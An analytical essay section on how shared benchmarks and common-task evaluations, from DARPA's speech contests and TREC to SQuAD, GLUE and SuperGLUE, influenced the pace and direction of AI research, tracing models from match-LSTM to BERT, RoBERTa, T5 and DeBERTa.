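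### Instant scoring lets a group try more ideas

Suppose one idea in 50 improves a system. On average, a group that tests two ideas a week will wait about six months for a success, while a group that tests ten a day will wait five days, even if its ideas are no better.

The language researcher Kenneth Church recalls that people who had objected to DARPA's twice-yearly tests began testing themselves every hour. Liberman, whom Campolo quotes, compared this to gambling and called the cycles of training and testing "addictive".

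In a commentary on Donoho that Lotfi and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht compares the whole field to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm produces many variations of a solution, keeps the best and varies those again. Recht adds that researchers fixate on goals they can reach by hill climbing and ignore other goals. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. His account explains why the field moves fast and why it might miss things.

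Instant scoring saves little time if each new version of a model takes a month to train. It should help most when researchers can learn from small, quick experiments. Image researchers, for example, tried out designs for ImageNet on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that more than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10. We would have reason to doubt the value of instant scoring if tasks that need human graders had advanced just as fast with similar money and computers.

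### A common number settles disputes

For its first three decades, AI had no agreed way to decide who was right. Koch and Peterson describe how John McCarthy expected intelligence to come from formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected it to emerge from many simple parts working together. Each had his own laboratory and students, and neither could prove the other wrong. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for. They watched speakers at meetings for "body language, perspiration, and nervousness", according to a history that Koch and Peterson quote.

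A test score is better evidence that a method works than the effort that went into it. In DARPA's speech recognition contests of 1987 and 1988, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" beat a rule-based system.

Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Hardt calls benchmarks the "iron rule" of machine learning. Builders may use any training method and need not explain why it works, but a model's rank depends on its test score. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about this research, goes further, describing the benchmark as the only thing that moderates what researchers do. That seems too strong as history, because Koch and Peterson show that in the field's early years, the editor of its first journal also asked for theoretical and psychological analysis.

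If scores settle disputes, researchers should drop a losing approach within a few years, even one they have built their careers on. If they kept using it, or if each camp kept a benchmark on which it won, scores would be settling very little. Campolo notes that evaluation results cannot explain why researchers accepted a particular benchmark. A score can therefore settle an argument between people who already agree on what to measure, but McCarthy and Minsky disagreed about what to measure.

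### Disclosure lets others build on the winner

*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) argues that machine learning advances quickly because of "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers share their data and ready-to-run code, and compete on a common challenge. Someone who hears about a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes and start changing it. Before this, anyone trying to repeat a published result was likely to run into undocumented steps, so experienced researchers tended to distrust each other's results.

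Donoho expects progress to be notably slower if any of the three parts is missing:

| Missing part | What researchers lack | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| a common challenge | an agreed task and measure of improvement | exploratory data analysis |
| shared code | a way to build directly on the winner's work | the Netflix Prize |
| shared data | a common set of examples for comparing methods | clinical research on private patient records |

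DARPA required all contestants to share their methods. SuperGLUE's rules do not require teams to release their models, so sharing depends more on researchers' habits than on the leaderboard.

If disclosure matters, each new leading system should reuse recognizable parts of earlier ones, and progress should be slower in contests where teams share less. Some evidence goes against the second prediction. The Netflix Prize made matrix factorization popular even though most teams did not share code, so a visible result and a description of the method may sometimes be enough. Koch and Peterson also report that OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code after GPT-3 in 2020, and language models kept improving quickly. Companies that can afford to redo each other's work apparently need less disclosure than Donoho suggests. He relies mostly on examples and almost 50 years of experience, rather than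 measured rates of progress.

### Visible gains attract people and money

Outsiders can also see from a score that something has improved. In the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch says that perhaps five graduate students can evaluate a given paper in detail, but a benchmark makes the paper's contribution clear to many more people.

The best-known case is AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Koch and Peterson estimate that by 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI, while the US government was spending a little over $6 billion.

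If jumps in benchmark scores attract investment, the investment should come after the jumps. If it came first, the scores would reflect money that had arrived for other reasons. The history is mixed, since Google founded Google Brain in 2011, before AlexNet's win. Once money arrives, it also pays for larger models, which raise the scores further, so it becomes very hard to tell how much of the progress to credit to the benchmark.

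Donoho suspects that methods other than AlexNet's could have won. He cites later work in which a different, more explainable design achieved a similar gain, and argues that the investment might have gone to that design if somebody had entered it in 2012. If so, the contest strongly influenced which methods the field developed, as well as how fast.

### Steering a field by defining its metric

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, in their guide for the Center for AI Safety, conclude that anyone who wants researchers to work on a neglected problem should create a metric for it. Hendrycks has done this successfully with MMLU, the multiple-choice test he helped create. Hardt notes that technology executives now quote their models' MMLU scores to shareholders.

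Hendrycks and Woodside also explain why so few benchmarks become widely used. A benchmark has to be easy to use, cheap to score, hard to game, suitably difficult and relevant to a real problem, and lacking just one such quality can be enough to make it fail. If a benchmark needed ten such qualities and had an 80% chance of achieving each, it would have all ten only about 11% of the time. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so popular ones tend to stay popular. Hendrycks and Woodside consider the hardest part of making a benchmark to be turning a vague idea into a single number.

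They also list some avoidable mistakes. Few researchers have the skills for a benchmark that combines language, images and learning by trial and error. Some give up if the software is confusing. If current systems already score 90%, people assume there is little left to do. A benchmark's makers should also show that progress is possible by publishing a simple baseline and a method that beats it, as GLUE's makers did with joint training on all nine tasks.

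This advice is plausible, but it comes from experience rather than a comparison of successful and failed benchmarks. A benchmark might also become popular because researchers were already moving towards its subject. To show that the benchmark steered them, we would want to see work on its subject grow faster after its release than work on similar subjects without a new benchmark. Even then, researchers might be working to raise a score that is a poor measure of progress on the problem. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that researchers can solve a benchmark without solving the problem behind it.

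### How accuracy crowded out other values

Koch and Peterson give the fullest argument that this way of working has serious drawbacks. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers, government officials and technology executives, and analyzed 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

In most sciences, they argue, researchers judge a contribution by several values, including accuracy, simplicity, efficiency, explainability and consistency with theory. They reach agreement slowly, through peer review and by choosing whether to use one another's work. Benchmarking is much faster because it measures only one of these values, predictive accuracy.

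The narrowing took time. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate but had different strengths. Decision trees, for example, were easy to explain, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees. Papers often included a "learning curve", a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods learned well from little data. Tables of final accuracy later largely replaced these graphs.

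To measure the change, Koch and Peterson searched the papers for keywords related to five approaches and estimated how many new papers appeared on each over time. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing exponentially, the other approaches' share of papers shrank. We would expect this quick switch if researchers use scores to settle disputes.

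The counts do not show how much of the switch was due to benchmarks. Benchmarks made the advantage of big networks obvious, but Koch and Peterson stress that graphics cards and very large datasets had just made such networks practical. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but graphics cards allowed its builders to give it 60 million parameters.

Their interviews help explain why researchers did not spread out again. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computation "the path of least resistance", because it guarantees some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. François Chollet, who develops machine learning software, expected researchers to look for new directions once larger models stopped producing gains, but said that investors' appetite for scale had so far been "insane".

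Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarks and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. These networks are so hard to understand that reviewers struggle to judge them by anything except their scores.

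### Concentration on a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and three other researchers measured a related kind of narrowing. They used Papers with Code data on tens of thousands of papers and about 130 research communities, each working on one kind of task. Koch told AIhub that many communities relied on a few datasets, and that this concentration had been increasing since 2015. About 12 of roughly 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use.

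Communities also tended to borrow datasets made for other tasks, even when they had created their own. Koch suggests that researchers may need a widely recognized dataset for their results to be taken seriously, even if a less familiar one would suit the task better. Language researchers were a partial exception, creating more datasets and borrowing less than others.

Koch says that the study measured a risk and did not test whether concentration had distorted progress. Some concentration is the purpose of a benchmark, so we cannot tell from these figures alone how much is too much.

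### Proposals to judge ideas instead of scores

Two papers from 2026 argue that the field should reward more than high scores. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) wants reviewers to ask whether an idea predicts something that researchers can observe in real models. In his hypothetical example, theory suggests that a language model stays closer to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. Researchers could give several models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and measure how similar the output is to the prompt. If similarity did not rise with length, the idea would be wrong. A group with modest computers could run this test, and no model would have to beat another. He argues that such work currently suffers from a "complexity premium", because reviewers take large and complicated systems more seriously.

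Diaz-Rodriguez also discusses the good objection that researchers who design their own test may unconsciously adjust it to confirm their idea. A benchmark that somebody else made is harder to adjust like this. He answers that researchers who design their own tests should include controls, meaning cases in which the idea predicts no effect. That would help, but the same researchers would usually choose the controls.

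Lotfi and colleagues are more concerned about ideas whose value does not yet show up in the scores. They call the penalty on such ideas an "exaptation tax", after the biological term for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, researchers had proposed neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many more years. A new approach had to compete with systems that had been tuned for years. Lotfi and colleagues propose, among other things, that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list.

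They concede that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost, and every example they can give is an idea that eventually succeeded. Benchmarks eventually helped neural translation by showing that it had become better.

### The reply from the field's success

Koch and Peterson write that AI also made its most dramatic advances largely because of this narrowing, in which the field let outsiders set its goals and judge its work by narrow measures. The earlier period had plenty of variety and freedom, but also decades of unresolved quarrels and repeated collapses in funding. Koch and Peterson don't think anyone can say whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge overall.

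Lotfi and colleagues accept the success too, but they argue that benchmarks have "harvested more than" they have "planted". Neural networks could win in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on them through long periods when other methods looked better. This is a reasonable correction to Donoho, who explains how good ideas spread and improve but says much less about how unpromising ones survive. A field can advance quickly for years on ideas that its current rules would not have supported, and its scores would not show that few such ideas were left.

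## Which methods were developed on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

If shared scores speed up research, we should find signs of it in the systems that climbed these three leaderboards. Their design changed almost completely within a few years. These were the main steps, with F1 as the score for SQuAD:

| Benchmark | System | Year | Score | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Stanford's feature-based system | 2016 | 51.0 | features designed by hand |
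| SQuAD | match-LSTM with answer pointer | 2016 | 70.3 | a neural network that picks the answer's first and last word |
| SQuAD | BiDAF | 2016 | 77.3 | attention in both directions between passage and question |
| SQuAD | a question-answering network with ELMo | 2018 | 85.8 | word vectors from pretrained models |
| SQuAD | BERT | 2018 | 93.2 | fine-tuning of an entire pretrained network |
| GLUE | ELMo multi-task baseline | 2018 | 70.0 | pretrained word vectors and joint training |
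| GLUE | GPT | 2018 | 72.8 | a pretrained transformer |
| GLUE | BERT | 2018 | 80.5 | pretraining that uses the words on both sides |
| GLUE | XLNet | 2019 | 88.4 | prediction of words in shuffled order |
| GLUE | RoBERTa | 2019 | 88.5 | much longer training of BERT's design |
| SuperGLUE | BERT with extra training tasks | 2019 | 71.5 | an intermediate round of training |
| SuperGLUE | RoBERTa | 2019 | 84.6 | the same recipe as on GLUE |
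| SuperGLUE | T5 | 2019 | 88.9 | 11 billion parameters and a single text format for all tasks |
| SuperGLUE | DeBERTa | 2021 | 90.3 | separate vectors for a word's meaning and position |

Small differences in the table mean little, because some of the scores come from ensembles, which combine the answers of several trained copies of a model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* a SQuAD score of 93.2 for an ensemble of seven copies and 91.8 for a single copy. The SuperGLUE paper also gives BERT a slightly lower GLUE score, 80.2.

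### From hand-made features to two vectors

Stanford's feature-based system chose its answers only from grammatical phrases, so it could never exactly match the 22.7% of correct answers in the development set that were not such phrases. It also relied heavily on features that pair question words with words in or near the answer, and on features that trace grammatical links between them. When Rajpurkar and colleagues removed both groups, F1 fell from 51.0 to 35.8.

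Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, let a neural network learn what to compare. Their system uses LSTMs, networks that go through a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. It works in three stages:

1. LSTMs turn each word of the passage and the question into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words.
2. Another LSTM, the match-LSTM, goes through the passage. At each word it gives every question word a weight for how relevant it is, which researchers call attention, and combines the weighted question with the passage word.
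3. A "pointer network" uses the results to choose the first and last word of the answer.

The answer can now be any stretch of the passage. Wang and Jiang had already built the match-LSTM to compare two sentences in natural language inference, and the pointer network also existed before SQuAD. SQuAD gave them a reason to combine the two and enough examples to train the combined model.

The score also helped the method spread. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar dataset of questions about news articles, used the match-LSTM as a baseline because it was easy to build and did well on SQuAD. By then, three months after Wang and Jiang's paper, other systems had overtaken it.

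One of the best-known methods was BiDAF, by Minjoon Seo and colleagues. It computes attention in both directions, estimating which question words matter for each passage word and which passage words matter most for the question. For the next two years, many teams worked on variations of this design.

ELMo improved such systems by changing only their input. Earlier systems gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared. ELMo runs two pretrained language models over the sentence, one from left to right and one from right to left, and builds each word's vector from both. "Board" therefore gets different vectors in "room and board" and in "he nailed a board across the window". Matthew Peters and colleagues, who created ELMo, added it to an existing SQuAD network and raised its F1 from 81.1 to 85.8.

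BERT then made most of the specialized design unnecessary. It takes the question and passage together and produces a vector T for every word. Fine-tuning for SQuAD adds only two new vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. A stretch from word i to word j gets the score

S · T_i + E · T_j, where j is not before i,

and the system returns the stretch with the highest score. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", i and j should both be the position of "gravity". To handle the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues gave "no answer" a score of its own and set the threshold for choosing it on the development set. This reached 83.1 F1, five points above the previous leader.

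### GPT, BERT and their successors on GLUE

GLUE's best baseline also used ELMo. OpenAI's GPT replaced the LSTMs with a transformer, a network in which attention lets each word's vector draw directly on other words, however far away they are. Computers can process all the words in parallel, which makes training on much more text practical. OpenAI fine-tuned the entire pretrained network for each task instead of passing its vectors to a separate network.

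GPT learned by predicting the next word, so it could use only the words before it, while BERT uses the words on both sides. A model that was given the next word would have nothing to predict, so Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the words at random, hid most of them, and trained BERT to recover them. They added a second exercise, next-sentence prediction, in which BERT predicts whether one piece of text followed another in the original.

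About 4.5 points of BERT's 7-point lead over GPT on GLUE came without making the model larger, although BERT also had more training text. The BERT paper reports average scores for two versions of the model, leaving out WNLI, the pronoun task. The smaller version, which is the same size as GPT and has nearly the same design, averaged 79.6, compared with 75.1 for GPT. The larger version has three times as many parameters and averaged 82.1.

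XLNet addressed a weakness in BERT's training. When both words of "New York" are hidden, BERT predicts each one separately, so its prediction of "York" cannot use "New". XLNet predicts words one after another in shuffled orders, so each prediction can use words from either side, including those already predicted. It scored almost 8 points higher than BERT on GLUE.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, matched XLNet's score within weeks by training BERT's architecture for longer, in larger batches, and on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. They concluded that BERT had been trained too little. Most of XLNet's lead over BERT therefore probably came from more training and data. Its new method may also have contributed, because a small XLNet trained on BERT's original text scored 85.8% on MNLI, the largest inference task, compared with 84.7% for a retrained BERT of the same size.

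### Two small tasks that were stuck

Pretraining alone was not enough to do well on RTE, the inference task with only 2,500 training examples. GPT was pretrained but scored 56.0%, which is close to guessing and below the ELMo baseline's 58.9%. The smaller BERT model scored 66.4% and the larger one 70.1%.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a much larger set of very similar examples, before fine-tuning it on RTE. This raised its accuracy on RTE from 71.6% to 79.0%, about twice the gain from replacing the smaller BERT with the larger one. By July 2019, the best systems had reached 86.3%. RTE's training set had not grown, so all of this improvement came from better use of other data and from better models.

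Teams had mostly given up on WNLI and submitted the most common answer every time, which scores 65.1%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues (2019) beat that score in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* by making more training data. Their program found Wikipedia sentences in which a noun appears twice and hid the second occurrence. The model then had to choose between the right noun and another one from the sentence. In a made-up example, the model reads "The farmer sold the horse because the *blank* was old" and has to choose between "farmer" and "horse".

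Sentences like these need no human labelling. Kocijan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on them and on an existing collection of pronoun problems, which raised its WNLI score to 74.7%. Other teams combined similar data with stronger systems and soon reached 90.4%. A shortage of training examples explained at least part of BERT's earlier difficulty with the task, which had looked like a lack of everyday knowledge.

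SuperGLUE's BERT baselines did not use this trick. They scored 64.3% on the benchmark's version of the task, slightly worse than always giving the same answer. Matching the 90.4% would have raised their average over the eight tasks by about 3 points, so some of SuperGLUE's original headroom came from omitting a method that researchers already knew.

### SuperGLUE and the effect of size

Wang and colleagues expected that significant progress on SuperGLUE would require substantive innovations in areas such as learning from few examples. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) lists RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture, at 84.6 by October 2019, 13 points above the best baseline. The gain was large, but it did not come from the kind of innovation Wang and colleagues seem to have had in mind.

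Google's T5 went further in the same direction by treating every task as turning one text into another. For an inference example, it writes out a word such as "entailment". One model can then handle inference, question answering and translation without a special output layer for each. But T5's performance also depended heavily on its size. A version with 220 million parameters scored 76.2 on SuperGLUE, almost 13 points below the largest version.

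DeBERTa is evidence that model design still mattered. Microsoft's researchers gave each word one vector for its content and another for its position, and calculated attention from both. A single model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9, a point more than the largest T5, which has seven times as many parameters. An ensemble scored 90.3, the figure in the table.

### Decisions that builders made by benchmark score

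The clearest evidence that benchmarks shaped these models comes from ablations, experiments in which builders remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Devlin and colleagues justified BERT's main ideas this way, using SQuAD and four GLUE tasks:

| Version of the smaller BERT | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 88.5 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 |
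| without next-sentence prediction | 87.9 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| also limited to earlier words, like GPT | 77.8 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 |

Using the context on both sides of a word made a large difference on SQuAD and on MRPC, where a system judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Next-sentence prediction seemed to matter mainly on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

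Liu and colleagues later retested next-sentence prediction and found they could drop it. Without it, the SQuAD 1.1 score stayed at 90.4 F1 and MNLI accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7%. They suspect that BERT's makers had removed the task but still fed the model pairs of separate text segments, which would have put that version at a disadvantage. Their comparison did not include QNLI, where BERT's score had fallen most without the task, but the finished RoBERTa set a new record on QNLI without it.

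Shared tasks made it much easier to notice that the two results conflicted, which let a second team find a probable mistake in a very influential paper within nine months.

These experiments used the public development sets, not the leaderboard. Devlin and colleagues submitted each version of BERT to GLUE's server only once. So the ranking probably had little influence on BERT's detailed design, and the standard tasks and metrics probably had much more. The leaderboard could still have influenced which problems the team chose and how quickly others heard about the result.

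Practical concerns also outweighed scores in two of RoBERTa's design choices. Its method of splitting text into pieces did slightly worse on some tasks, but it can represent any text without an "unknown" symbol. Its training text was not arranged in the best-scoring way, because that made batches vary in size.

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Colin Raffel and colleagues developed T5 by starting from one standard model, changing one thing at a time, and comparing the results on GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, a summarization task and three translation tasks. They varied the model's structure, the pretraining task, the pretraining text, the fine-tuning method and the model's size.

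The choice of benchmark affects which methods look valuable. Pretraining raised the standard model's GLUE average from 66.2 to 83.3 but hardly changed its score for translating English into French, a task with so many training examples that a model can learn it without pretraining. Researchers who judged methods only by English–French translation would have had little reason to adopt pretraining.

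### Progress that did not depend on GLUE

Pretraining began well before GLUE. Devlin and colleagues trace pretrained word vectors in neural networks back to at least 2008. They trace the method of pretraining a network on unlabelled text, then fine-tuning it, back to 2015. GLUE's baselines used ELMo and CoVe, two pretraining methods that others had recently published. GPT appeared about two months after GLUE, hardly enough time for the benchmark to have prompted it. The transformer came from translation research in 2017.

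This is stronger evidence against a special role for GLUE than against benchmarks in general. "Deep Contextualized Word Representations" reported ELMo's results on SQuAD and other shared datasets, and "Attention Is All You Need" reported the transformer's results on standard translation tests. Without GLUE, researchers would probably have compared BERT and its rivals on another collection of tasks. The comparison might have been slower and messier, but it's hard to say by how much.

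Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on GLUE to larger models, more computing power and more data, as well as to better designs. Researchers did not need GLUE to find that larger models were better. Devlin and colleagues trained six sizes of BERT and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts a hidden one. As the models grew, perplexity fell from 5.84 to 3.23, and accuracy on MNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. Both measures ranked the six models in the same order, so perplexity alone would have been enough to identify the largest as the best.

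Perplexity is much less useful for comparing different kinds of pretraining. GPT predicts the next word from earlier ones, while BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, so their perplexities measure different things. Perplexity can mislead even within one method. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT in batches 32 times as large, perplexity improved from 3.99 to 3.77, but MNLI accuracy stayed about the same. A shared task was therefore more valuable for choosing between methods than for deciding to make them bigger.

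Scores on some benchmarks also rose suddenly because of methods developed on other tasks. On SWAG, a 2018 test in which a system picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, the best initial baseline scored 59.2%. BERT scored 86.3% a few months later. Such jumps suggest that the new methods were good at more than the tasks used to develop them. They also mean that a steep rise on one leaderboard may have little to do with the people competing on it.

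### Do popular leaderboards progress faster?

Storks and colleagues compared the number of public submissions to several leaderboards with the gap in performance between the best system and people. They saw no relationship among leaderboards with few submissions. On the few with many submissions, systems had overtaken people, and they had made the most progress on the two most popular, SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0.

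This fits the idea that competition speeds up progress, but a handful of popular benchmarks is very little evidence. Large training sets may also explain both the popularity and the progress, because they attract researchers and make a task easier for a neural network to learn. Storks and colleagues saw the highest scores and some of the biggest improvements on benchmarks with over 100,000 examples, such as SQuAD 1.1, SWAG and GLUE, though the overall correlation with size was not statistically significant.

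Age could produce the same pattern, because older benchmarks have had more time to collect both submissions and improvements. Progress may also cause popularity, since teams may prefer a leaderboard where scores are rising and leave one that seems stuck or flawed. On the Story Cloze Test, where a system chooses the right ending for a short story, researchers found that a system could often pick the ending from its style alone. Submissions later largely stopped, although a fairly large gap between systems and people remained.

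More submissions can also raise the top score by luck alone. Storks and colleagues complain that SQuAD 1.1 received hundreds of entries, many only slightly better than others. They think researchers should have moved to newer, harder tests. RoBERTa supports part of their complaint, because it used a better training procedure to beat many BERT variants that had more elaborate designs.

A more convincing test would compare leaderboards that opened at about the same time and had similar tasks and amounts of data, but attracted different numbers of teams for some unrelated reason. The survey's data do not allow this comparison.

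### Who still uses these benchmarks

GLUE is still useful to people who build small encoder models. These are successors of BERT that classify or search text instead of writing it, and companies use them where a large language model would be too slow or expensive. DistilBERT was an early example of using GLUE to measure how much performance a model loses when it is made smaller. It has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and runs 60% faster, but keeps 97% of BERT's GLUE performance.

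Newer encoders such as ModernBERT (2024) and NeoBERT (2025) also report GLUE scores, partly because the scores allow a direct comparison with BERT and RoBERTa. In *Seq vs Seq*, Orion Weller and colleagues (2025) trained encoders and text-generating models on the same data and compared them on MNLI, one of GLUE's tasks. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a text-generating model with a billion. The text-generating models did better on tasks that require writing.

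Researchers who study evaluation also use these benchmarks. The 2026 "train-before-test" study included seven GLUE tasks, and several recent studies of shortcuts use MNLI or SQuAD. The benchmarks' age helps these researchers, because others have already documented many of the flaws in the data.

Developers of the largest models have mostly stopped using these benchmarks. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE in 2020, where it scored 71.8 with 32 solved examples per task and no fine-tuning, slightly above the original BERT baselines. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 report mainly gave results for professional exams, MMLU, mathematics and programming. Frontier laboratories now report results on much harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, and on long tasks that a model carries out as an agent.

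## Evidence from speech recognition, search and other fields

Language researchers used shared tests long before SQuAD, so SQuAD's history has no period without benchmarks to use as a comparison. Speech recognition has such a period because its researchers had no common test until the mid-1980s, but for the last decade of that time they also had hardly any US government money.

### Pierce's attack and DARPA's return

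John Pierce was a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 a committee he chaired reported that machine translation was not very good. He criticized speech recognition more harshly in a 1969 letter, comparing its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, so nobody learned anything definite.

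According to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015), US funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years. DARPA paid for one more attempt at speech understanding from 1972 to 1975, then gave up on that too.

DARPA came back in the mid-1980s with the common task framework. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, while Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan from the National Security Agency. In Liberman's description, the framework already had the main parts of a modern benchmark: shared training data, hidden test data and automatic scoring. The organizers consulted researchers before publishing the task definition, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral party, wrote the scoring software. When the results came out, participants had to explain their methods to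 DARPA and each other.

Neutral scoring addressed Pierce's worry about deceit, and disclosure addressed his complaint that nobody learned anything. One researcher grumbled that working this way was like being back in first grade.

The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses recorded examples to estimate how likely each sequence of words is to have produced the sounds. BBN's system won by a small margin, which could have been a fluke. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won clearly. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but Koch and Peterson explain that computers had been too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train them well. The contest showed which method worked better once computers and the supply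 of recordings had improved, but it did not cause those improvements.

### Three decades of error rates

Speech researchers measure the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the correct transcript. S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted. If it transcribes "buy paper towels today" as "by paper towels", it has made one substitution and one deletion in four words, so the error rate is 50%.

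| Type of speech | Period | Lowest word error rates |
|---|---|---|
| broadcast news | 1997 | 16.2% |
| broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% |
| telephone conversations (Switchboard) | around 2000 | 20–30% |
| telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 2017 | about 5% |
| audiobooks, clear recordings (LibriSpeech) | 2026 | under 2% |
| audiobooks, harder recordings (LibriSpeech) | 2026 | under 4% |

The broadcast figures come from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). The audiobook figures come from Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), which describes both audiobook tests as saturated. Microsoft reported the 2017 result. The rows for different types of speech are not comparable, because speech read aloud is much easier to transcribe than a phone call.

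In Liberman's experience, error rates on a shared task usually fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor. The drop from 16.2% to 13.5% is a reduction of one sixth, and at that pace errors would halve in just under four years. If the 1998 recordings were easier, the real improvement was smaller. Switchboard results did not improve this steadily. Liberman describes the error rate as stalled around 2000, and it fell quickly only after teams adopted deep neural networks about a decade later. Researchers had a shared test during both periods, so the test alone cannot explain the change of pace.

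A low average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. TIMIT, one of the first datasets from DARPA's program, had 630 speakers, and *Datasets* reports that 26 of them were Black and 70% were men. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those companies trained their systems on their own, much larger collections, so TIMIT did not directly cause this gap. But a leaderboard that reports one average gives teams little reason to look for such a gap.

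### Money, data and computers arrived together

The large improvement in speech recognition after 1987 can't be credited to the contests alone, because DARPA funding arrived at the same time. According to a summary by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, Liberman and Wayne's history credits strong multiyear funding, growing datasets and rapidly increasing computing power alongside the common tasks.

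Some of that money arrived because of the contests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other kind of program could have been funded in the United States at the time. If they are right, the contests deserve credit for restarting the research, even if any other well-funded program would have progressed just as fast. Liberman and Wayne, who wrote about DARPA's side of this history, took part in it, as did Church, a leading advocate of statistical methods, so all three may remember it favorably.

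Liberman says that many groups joined the evaluations without any funding because they found it so useful to share methods and results. Shared evaluation also spread far beyond DARPA's contractors. None of the 34 presentations he looked at from a 1983 conference on language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at a large 2010 conference did. This is strong evidence that researchers changed how they worked, but much weaker evidence about how fast their methods improved.

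### Search engines at TREC

Search offers a better measurement of progress. Before TREC, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, used about 750,000. Soboroff explains in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* that NIST took on a cost no single research team could afford.

Nobody could read 750,000 documents for every test question, so NIST used a method called pooling. It collected the 100 documents that each system ranked highest, merged the lists into a pool, and had a person judge every document in it. This came to about 1,500 judgments per question. A later study found that systems that had not contributed to the pool still got fair scores.

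TREC's main metric was mean average precision. Suppose a collection has two documents relevant to a question, and a system ranks them first and fourth. At rank 1, the only document so far is relevant, so precision is 1. At rank 4, two of the four documents are relevant, so precision is 0.5. The average precision for that question is the mean of these two values, 0.75, and the system's final score is the mean of its average precision over all questions.

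To test whether scores were rising only because the questions were getting easier, researchers at Cornell University kept the version of their search engine, SMART, from each of the first seven TRECs and ran every version on every year's test. *The Text REtrieval Conferences (TRECs)* (Voorhees and Harman, 1998) reports that effectiveness roughly doubled. An engine that found three good documents in its top ten in 1992 would probably find six by 1998. The questions had become harder, so the yearly scores showed only part of the improvement.

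The later versions had an advantage on the early tests, since their builders had already seen those questions. But the 1998 version also clearly beat the 1992 version on the 1998 questions, which were new to both. So adaptive overfitting cannot explain the whole gain.

We don't know how much SMART would have improved without TREC. Some of the early gain probably came from getting systems to cope with so much text. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, describe the second TREC as the first true baseline. They also cite gains for SMART of 20–25% a year up to 1997. At that rate, SMART's performance would double in about three to four years, so progress seems to have slowed towards the end of the period, even though the number of participating groups was still growing.

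### What TREC was worth

Rowe and colleagues at the research institute RTI International tried to estimate what would have happened without TREC. They asked researchers in companies, universities and government how they had used its data and workshops, and what these were worth to them. They compared these benefits with the cost of running and taking part in the program. According to NIST, researchers gained at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for every dollar that NIST and its partners invested.

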